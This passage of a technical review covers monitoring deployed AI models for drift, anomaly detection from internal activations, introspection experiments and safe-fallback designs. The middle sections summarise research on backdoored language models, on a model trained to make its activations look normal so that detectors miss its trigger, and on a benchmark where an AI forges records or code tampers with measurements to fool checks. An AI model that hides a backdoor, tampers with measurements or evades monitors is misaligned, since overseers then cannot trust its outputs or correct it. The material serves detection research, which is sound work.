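The weakness of this test is that it tracks the average risk since deployment, so it responds slowly when conditions drift. Suppose U is 6.5% and ε is two points, so the alarm needs a lower bound above 8.5%. If a model handles 10,000 cases with 5% errors and then starts getting 10% wrong, the average takes about 23,000 more cases to reach 8.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks an average since deployment, so the same arithmetic applies. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy: start a new test at every case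 and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers the average wait for a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related scheme that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

### Evidence from hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tracked the AUROC over time of a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 findings, and compared it with MMD tests on compressed versions of the images, on the model's outputs and on both together. The data were 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada.

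When COVID-19 arrived, the AUROC hardly changed, but the combined test detected the shift after a delay. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. However, COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, and a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The stable AUROC shows that the model still did its original task about as well as before, but not whether that task was still enough.

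The tests detected some changes more easily than others. In artificial mixtures of 4,000 images, the combined test detected a change when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for patients over 65. When the added patients were men, it took 40% with 4,000 images, and the test detected nothing with 500. The dataset averages about 130 images a day, so collecting 4,000 takes a month, and a hospital a tenth of the size would need most of a year.

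A fixed sample can hide a decline in a model's accuracy. Suppose staff check 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. By monitoring the model's inputs, staff would see that the mix of patients had changed and that the sample should change too.

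*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs and needed no labels. It detected shifts between hospital types, between age groups, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not between men and women or after an upgrade to a heart test. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but did find one in April 2020, during the first lockdown, when it used a rolling 14-day window, so the result depended on the length of the window.

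Some of these shifts reduced performance. With the changes in blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An overall average can hide a drop like this. Checking each group separately works only if the hospital records what defines the group, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that hospitals often don't record this information.

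Both studies replayed old records, and there is much less evidence from live monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since its team began in 2019, but has only recently paid more attention to monitoring them. They add that few others have reported practical experience.

### Retraining, recalibrating and withdrawing

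An alarm doesn't identify its cause, so the first step is to look for a fault. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. Retraining would fit the model to the wrong readings, and the model would fail again when someone corrected the module.

If the inputs are sound, a sample of recent labelled cases can show whether the model needs recalibration or retraining. Recalibration is enough when the model still ranks patients correctly but its probabilities are wrong. For example, after vaccination, patients with predicted risks of 40% and 10% might have true risks of 20% and 4%, and a modest sample is enough to estimate the correction. Retraining is necessary when the ranking has deteriorated or a new category has appeared, and it requires many more labels. If errors could injure people and no repair is ready,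 the hospital should restrict or withdraw the model. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, this happened during the pandemic to a widely used sepsis alert system, which could not adapt to the changed patient population.

Subasri and colleagues simulated retraining triggered by drift alarms and report significantly better performance during the pandemic. But retraining on drifted data can also make a model worse, and the harm is hardest to notice when the model has influenced its own labels. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the outcome, which changes the labels used to evaluate the model. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with a certain pattern would die without extra treatment. The model flags them, doctors treat them,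 and ten die. The recorded risk is now 10%. A model retrained on these records would stop flagging such patients, and if doctors relied on it, deaths would rise back towards 40.

Retraining only on recent data is risky when a change is temporary. A model retrained only on patients from the first lockdown, for example, would fit hospital conditions that soon ended. Training on all the data to date is safer, but the model adapts more slowly. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent cases until it detects a change, then retraining on the data since that change. This method identifies the data that match current conditions, but it can't predict whether those conditions will last.

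Each retrained model also needs new tests because evidence about the previous version may no longer apply (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). If the monitor allows errors to rise two points above the latest version's rate each time, five rounds of retraining could raise the error rate by ten points without an alarm. A fixed limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%, prevents this, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works with one.

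## What a model's internal states reveal and what it can report about them

A model can reach correct answers by a method that will later fail, as the X-ray model did when it relied on a printed letter. Drift monitors would raise no alarm until the method failed. To catch the problem earlier, a monitor needs information about how the model reaches its answers.

"Self-monitoring" covers two ways of getting information about a model's internal states. A separate program can read the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next, or the model can answer questions about its own processing. The program may misinterpret the activations, but the model's answers may be unrelated to them.

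### Linear probes

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier whose input is the list of activations h at one layer. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The developers collect examples with and without some property, such as false and true statements, and choose w and b so that p is high when the property is present. They leave the network itself unchanged, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

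A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples. For instance, the classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on a language model's internal features did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which developers can't collect for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

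### A normal reading for an abnormal reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which needs only examples of normal operation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a steady picture because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will swap it for a fake between two frames. The predicted pictures are identical, so checking the output can't distinguish the two cases.

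The proposed test has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is known to be in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own calculations, of why it predicts a steady picture in those cases. For example, the model may represent light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.
3. When the model predicts a steady picture for a new case, check whether the same explanation still applies.

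In the robbery, it doesn't apply. The arrangement of atoms changed, and the picture is steady only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary. A strange input that the model processes in its usual way is not a mechanistic anomaly. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. Experiments have therefore used statistical substitutes, most of which test whether the activations look like those from trusted cases.

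### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested many such substitutes at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained language models to answer correctly when the question mentioned a character like "Alice", and to follow a consistent but unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The detector had to recognise when a model was using Bob's rule, without having seen any examples of it.

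The detector first recorded the model's activations on easy questions with four Alice-like names. It then scored how far the activations on hard questions with new names lay from the recorded ones. The new names mattered because an earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the name. EleutherAI had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version.

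The table shows average AUROCs on the harder version. Attribution estimates how much the final answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced, for example by its average value. Attribution is closer to Christiano's idea because it concerns what produced the answer.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
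| Local outlier factor on attribution | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| "Quantum entropy" on activations, which also uses unlabelled test questions | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detectors perfectly separated the two ways of answering in both models. On questions about the populations of cities, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing.

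Llama's results were also close to chance on four other tasks, but three of those are weak evidence against the detectors because Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob. On population and sentiment, Llama did behave differently, and the detectors mostly missed it. The science questions were one of the three tasks Llama had not properly learned, but the detectors also did little better than chance on them for Mistral (0.524). This is probably because the easy and hard questions differed so much. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal answers to the hard questions could look unusual.

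Detection depended on how far apart the two ways of answering were inside the network. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = (distance between the average Alice and Bob activations)² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer can't use the separation to decide whether to trust a detector, because calculating it requires examples of the abnormal behaviour.

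A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements didn't transfer well either, averaging an AUROC of 0.642 on the Mistral model. Attribution sometimes helped. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. But EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* states that none of its mechanistic methods consistently did better than methods that use only activations. EleutherAI gave this work a lower priority after the disappointing results on Llama.

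### Tampered measurements

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test closer to the diamond example. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created four datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something is true. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a "real positive" if the thing is true and a "fake positive" if it is false.

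| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that act on a simulated vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The code removes the diamond and alters all three readings | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | The AI forges the bank's website and records | The best probe beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
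| Texts rewritten according to rules | Emotions, predictions and film references in the new text | Other rules produce the same features | The best probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Short programs with tests | Whether the program passes each test | A wrong program passes every test | No method closed much of the gap to the ceiling |

The methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. They also use a trusted set of simple cases without tampering, but not the true answers for the other cases. To set the ceiling, the researchers trained a model on those true answers. That model was almost perfect on the stories, so a model could learn the difference from the text, and the difficulty was finding it without labels.

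The probe that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts learns from failed tampering. If the code alters the reading for shine but not the one for hardness, the measurements disagree, and the probe learns to separate such cases from trusted ones whose measurements agree. If failed and successful tampering produce similar activations, the probe will also flag the successful attempts.

Another method first removes what real and fake positives have in common. Let n be a unit vector that separates cases in which all measurements are positive from the rest. The method replaces each activation vector z with z − (z·n)n, which removes the component of z along n, and then trains a probe on the trusted cases. This is meant to make the probe use information about the diamond itself.

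The paper is inconsistent about the results on the vault programs. According to the text, no method came close to the ceiling, but according to the summary table, four did. The methods did worst on the short programs, the dataset that most resembles a problem developers have now. The model often failed to predict the test results for these programs, and a wrong program that passes its tests leaves no strong evidence of tampering. The researchers also built the fake positives into the data, so the benchmark doesn't show whether these methods would catch a model that had learned to tamper during training.

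### Comparing how answers respond to small changes

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that doesn't examine activations. The method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the model's original answer to the new input. The new input's score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

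Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that weakens its ability to detect wings will raise the loss on all ordinary photographs of aeroplanes. If the classifier labels another image "aeroplane" because somebody trained it to respond to a small checkerboard pattern, the same change has little effect on that label. The loss on that image then doesn't rise and fall with the loss on the ordinary photographs, although the classifier gives them all the same label.

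A hidden trigger like the checkerboard is called a backdoor, and researchers use backdoors because they know exactly when the abnormal process is active. In one test, a language model with 2 billion parameters replied with a hostile phrase whenever a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based detector and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Another model was trained further to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. On that model, the new method scored 1.000 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.910. On a model with 8 billion parameters and a simple trigger, the new method scored 0.987 to 0.992.

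These are the strongest results for mechanistic anomaly detection so far, but a planted backdoor is an unusually distinct process, and Keenan and colleagues scored only cases where the model behaved as trained. They also report that the method separates the two ways of answering in EleutherAI's quirky models and gives competitive results on unfamiliar images, but they call the evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. The method needs many more calculations per input than a probe. It also needs examples for which the developers trust the model's reasons as well as its answers, and these may be hard to find. If the X-ray model's trusted set were full of images with the printed letter, relying on the letter would look normal.

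Even a perfect detector of this kind could miss an undescribed insect that a classifier mistakes for a similar known species, because the classifier may use the same features in the same way for both.

### What would count as introspection

A language model can also answer direct questions about itself, but its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so it can produce a convincing description whatever is happening inside it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, sets four criteria for a genuine report:

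- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may fail this test, because it could have learned the phrase in training.
- The influence is internal. If a model recognises that someone has manipulated it by reading its own strange replies, anybody else could have done the same.
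- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because that word has become likely.

Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's report about itself draws on information about its internal states. If a second model can predict the first one's behaviour equally well from the same text, the first model didn't need that information to make its report. The reasoning that a model writes out before answering also reflects what the model does only imperfectly.

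### Injecting a concept

To test causal dependence, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this by concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations when the prompt is "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining vector v represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
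4. While it answers, replace the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.

A trial succeeded if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words at the best layer and strength, and less often at other settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

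An injection could make the model say yes without detecting anything. It might make every answer more likely to be yes, or make the model less sure of its usual "no". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise. The vector might also make the model tend to talk about bread, with "I detect an injected thought" as the easiest way to bring it up. Another version of the prompt let the model choose any concept to talk about if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

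Detection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection. Some descriptions in the successful answers, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be invented.

Another experiment tested whether a model can recognise words it didn't choose. The experimenter put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as the second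 criterion requires. The experiment also shows that a false internal signal can produce a false report.

Models also had some control over their activations. When told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, a model represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. Even when told not to, it represented aquariums slightly more strongly than words the prompt hadn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to the instruction.

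### Replications and simpler explanations

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models but found that detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept are separate abilities. The models often detected an injection without reliably naming the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". One of the Claude variants in Lindsey's study also favoured "apple" when it wrongly reported an injection. The models needed fewer words of output to detect an injection than to guess the concept correctly, which suggests that they did not detect it by first recognising the concept.

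Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in the assistant role it learned after pretraining. This agrees with Lindsey's finding that models without that training often reported injections that hadn't happened, and did no better than chance overall. Lindsey also co-authored the newer paper, so it isn't an independent check of that finding.

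Developers can also train the ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a trained model with 7 billion parameters correctly identified an injected thought about a volcano, a concept never injected during training. The skill can therefore extend to new concepts, but this result doesn't show that the model would report any other kind of disturbance.

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that they amount to introspection. An injected vector is a large, artificial disturbance, and a model might respond to it without representing anything about its own thoughts. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* raises a simple alternative, that injection just makes the model less certain. Lindsey's unrelated questions are evidence against this, and correctly naming 50 random words one time in five can't be luck. But the experiments don't directly demonstrate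 the fourth criterion, as Lindsey acknowledges, and the open models' poor naming suggests that much of the ability is detecting that something is unusual.

For robustness, that might be enough. The metacognitive loop also began by detecting an anomaly and diagnosed it later. A monitor needs a signal that something is wrong, whether or not the signal counts as introspection, and the signal's practical value would depend on how often it is right.

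### Whether either signal could trigger a response

How accurate a system's error flags need to be depends partly on the consequences of acting on a wrong one. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a system that turns mathematical word problems into equations and passes suspected errors to a stronger language model. Only 48.8% of its flags were right, yet the final accuracy was 87.7%, since a false alarm only led to an unnecessary second attempt. Conversely, even a very accurate flag is of little use if the system has no better answer to offer.

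Johnston and colleagues similarly conclude that activation monitors may be useful when the stakes are low but are not yet ready for high-stakes use. Combining two detectors can improve reliability. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor that takes little compute on every input, and their own method only on the inputs it flags. In the earlier example with one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, the detector raised 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If a second detector checked those alarms and confirmed 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so 64% of the remaining alarms would be right.

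This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that two activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROCs. The correlation was 0.60 between an activation-based detector and an attribution-based one. A second detector therefore needs to use a different kind of information. Keenan and colleagues haven't yet measured how independent their method is.

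A model's own report is a weaker trigger. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if one response in 1,000 involved a disturbance and the model reported 20% of disturbances, fewer than one report in 100 would be correct. The reports could still justify a quick check, especially if the true false-alarm rate is much lower.

A model's denial that it has been disturbed is very weak evidence. Suppose half of a model's responses involve a disturbance, and the model reports 20% of these and never raises a false alarm. After a denial, the chance of a disturbance is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, compared with 50% before the model was asked. A developer could run an extra check when the model reports a disturbance but shouldn't cancel other checks because it reports that nothing is wrong. These figures come from disturbances that researchers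 created and had told the model to expect, so the detection rate could be even lower for faults that arise in ordinary use.

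## Switching to a safe fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safer way to act and enough time left to use it. The safer option differs between systems. A lift is usually fail-safe, meaning that after a fault it enters a state where nobody gets hurt, normally by stopping with its doors shut. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep performing their essential function after a fault.

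Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually and within safe limits as conditions worsen. A chatbot that loses its connection to a search engine degrades gracefully if it keeps answering questions about grammar and warns users that it can't check today's news. A system recovers when it returns from an erroneous state to one from which it can continue the task correctly. The chatbot recovers when it reconnects and corrects any outdated answers it gave in the meantime. A system can fail safely without recovering, as when a lift stops between floors and its passengers have to wait inside until it runs again.

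### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a way to use a capable controller that nobody can verify. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is quick. If the fast program gives a wrong result or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The final result is always correct, and a faulty fast program can only delay it.

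A physical system often has no way to check whether a command is correct. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether the simple controller could still cope after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. The paper calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside R from then on. The architecture works like this:

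1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out whether the command could take the system out of R before the next check.
3. If it couldn't, the system carries out the command, even if it is a poor one.
4. If it could, the simple controller takes over while the system is still in R.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is safe and stable.

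Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The safety argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. The argument does assume that the rest of the system works correctly. Sha requires the simple controller to run on time and to be protected from faults in the complex software. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that safety is lost if the simple controller or the decision module fails to run correctly.

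### When an alarm comes too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

A vehicle with speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², this is 400/12, or 33.3 m. If half a second passes between the alarm and the start of braking, the vehicle travels another 10 m. The condition for stopping in time is therefore

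distance to obstacle ≥ v²/(2a) + v × delay = 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 m

An alarm raised less than 43.3 m from the obstacle is too late, however accurate the detector is.

| Distance when the alarm is raised | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops 6.7 m before the obstacle |
| 40 m | Hits it at 6.3 m/s |
| 30 m | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |
| 20 m | Hits it at 16.7 m/s |

Detectors are often more reliable when they combine evidence from several camera frames, but each extra second of waiting uses up 20 m. The decision module must also allow for what the complex controller might do before the switch. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay, the required distance grows to 48.9 m.

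The same formula shows how a car can degrade gracefully. If fog reduces the distance at which the car reliably recognises obstacles to 30 m, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 16.2 m/s or less. At 15 m, the limit is 10.7 m/s. A car that slows down as visibility falls stays in its recoverable set without needing to recognise any particular obstacle as unfamiliar.

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop. A decision module that still assumes 6 m/s² will switch about 33 m too late.

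For a system with many variables, calculating the full recoverable set may be impossible. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Developers can calculate a smaller set in advance, but the system will then switch to the backup more often than necessary. The decision module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. The problem remains open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that switching rules based on one-step-ahead predictions require little computation but become overcautious when the estimate of the safe region is restrictive.

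### Shields and learned recovery

A reinforcement learner needs similar protection during training, because some of the actions it tries could be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) propose a program called a shield. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

Developers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". They also supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment, and finds the states from which the system can always keep the rules, whatever the environment does in that model. A component called a shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

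In one example, a learner controls the valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though an overflow would still be seconds away.

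Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system always keeps the rules if the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The safety guarantee does not cover unfamiliar situations outside the model. If the system observes something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. Developers would do better to treat such an observation as an alarm and switch to a separate fallback.

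Building the model can be easy if the environment is itself a program, but nobody can automatically generate a complete model of a city street. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, including one with a slippery path beside lava. The shield limits the probability of ever reaching the lava to a threshold that developers choose.

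Recovery RL, published by Thananjeyan and colleagues in 2021, replaces the model with learning. The developers collect examples of safety violations in advance and use them to train a network that estimates

Q(s, a) = the discounted probability of a later violation after taking action a in state s

If the estimated risk Q is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce that risk takes over from the task policy. In six simulated tasks and one with a physical robot, the method balanced task success against violations better than five earlier methods. Unlike a shield, it gives no guarantee. The network may underestimate the risk in a state unlike its examples, which is when the system most needs the recovery policy.

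### Keeping a fallback available while a slower model decides

A system can face a hazard without exceeding any limit on position or speed. A drone may be physically able to land on a pad covered in burning debris, and its flight controller may have no variable for fire. A language model could recognise the danger from a description of the scene, but it may take several seconds to respond.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses two models to determine when a drone should switch to a fallback. A small, fast model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning, and compares it with embeddings from earlier normal operation. If none of them are similar, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing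 in a field, and decides whether the drone should continue or use one of them.

While the larger model is running, a planner keeps the fallbacks within reach. It calculates a route to each one and requires all the routes to start with the same movements for K time steps, the longest the language model should take. The drone flies this shared part while it waits, which usually slows it down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a safe plan at the start, the drone always stays within its physical limits and has at least one fallback available. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches it within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the planner's model of the drone's motion is correct, the answer arrives within K steps and the fallback regions are safe.

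They tested the method on 500 simulated scenarios:

| Planner | Reached the fallback chosen by the language model |
|---|---|
| Looks for a route only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks available but ignores the language model's delay | 23% |
| Allows for the delay | 100% |

The 100% figure measures how often the drone reached the chosen fallback, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, so the drone would have carried on as normal in about one dangerous case in nine.

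The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for the real drone, the small embedding model took 0.03 seconds on the type of computer the drone carries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, queried over a network with step-by-step reasoning, averaged 3.1 and 18.9 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly 47 m in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster and better at judging danger, but the planner will still need a reliable upper limit on the delay. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time. One option is to switch to a stored safe plan, as some of the Simplex designs described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* do when their run-time checks time out.

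The fast detector's accuracy also depends on what it has on record. In simulated driving, a version that worked directly on images wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes. When its record came only from routes without the anomalous objects, it wrongly flagged 57%, because it treated harmless new scenery as an anomaly.

### Needless switching

Frequent false alarms can lead people to turn a fallback off. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

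To find out when an automatic recovery would seem justified to pilots, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and start a recovery themselves when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This leaves little room for error, but the system uses one simple manoeuvre whose effect engineers can predict well.

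The priorities are reversed in a lift, because failing to detect a person in the doorway can injure them, while reopening the doors unnecessarily wastes only a few seconds. A car can also tolerate far more false alarms if it responds to doubtful ones by easing off the accelerator instead of braking hard.

Rapid switching back and forth between controllers is another problem. Suppose a car brakes because it is too close to an obstacle for its speed. After a moment of braking, it is back in the recoverable set, so the complex controller takes over, accelerates and triggers the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out parts and make passengers uncomfortable. A common remedy is to keep the simple controller in charge until the system meets a stricter condition for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be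 both safe and stable before a learned path-following controller takes over again.

### Shared blind spots

A fallback gives much less protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose a car's main controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and its fallback fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of the main controller's failures come from a dirty camera that the fallback also uses, both fail on about one trip in 10,000, 100 times as often. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem in AI agents. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail at once.

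Perception is an especially serious shared weakness because the decision module relies on it to determine the state of the system. In the braking example, the module compares the required 43.3 m with the measured distance to the obstacle. If a vision model doesn't recognise a one-wheeled electric board as an obstacle, the measured distance may be to a parked car 80 m further on. The module then calculates that there is plenty of room, and the car hits the board even though the Simplex logic worked correctly. A fallback that measures the distance to any solid object, for example with radar or laser ranging, would not depend on a list of known objects.

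Checking a fallback's inputs can also prevent it from making things worse. With faulty navigation data, the F-16 system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The system therefore doesn't activate if it detects a failure in a subsystem it relies on. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault is gone.

### Tasks with no safe default

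Many fallbacks depend on the system being able to stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues point out that stopping is often impossible or impractical. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead circle safely while its fuel lasts, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A car can stop, but stopping in the wrong place can cause harm, as some robotaxi incidents have shown. An AI agent that stops after deleting old records but before saving new ones may leave a database worse off than if it had finished.

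Declining to answer is usually a safe fallback for a chatbot, but not always. If a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed tablets, a bare refusal may delay treatment. A better fallback is to tell the parent to call the emergency services or a poison centre immediately. Developers can prepare this response in advance even if they don't trust the model's medical advice.

### Handing over to a person

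Passing control to a person is a common fallback, but the person needs time to understand the situation. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. They took longer when they had been busy with another task. At 20 m/s, a car travels 38 m in the shortest of these times and 514 m in the longest. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, but someone who has just grabbed the wheel may not yet know what the danger is.

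A handover therefore needs its own fallback. Like the drone waiting for the language model, the car must be able to stay safe for as long as the driver might take to respond, and it must act by itself if the driver doesn't.

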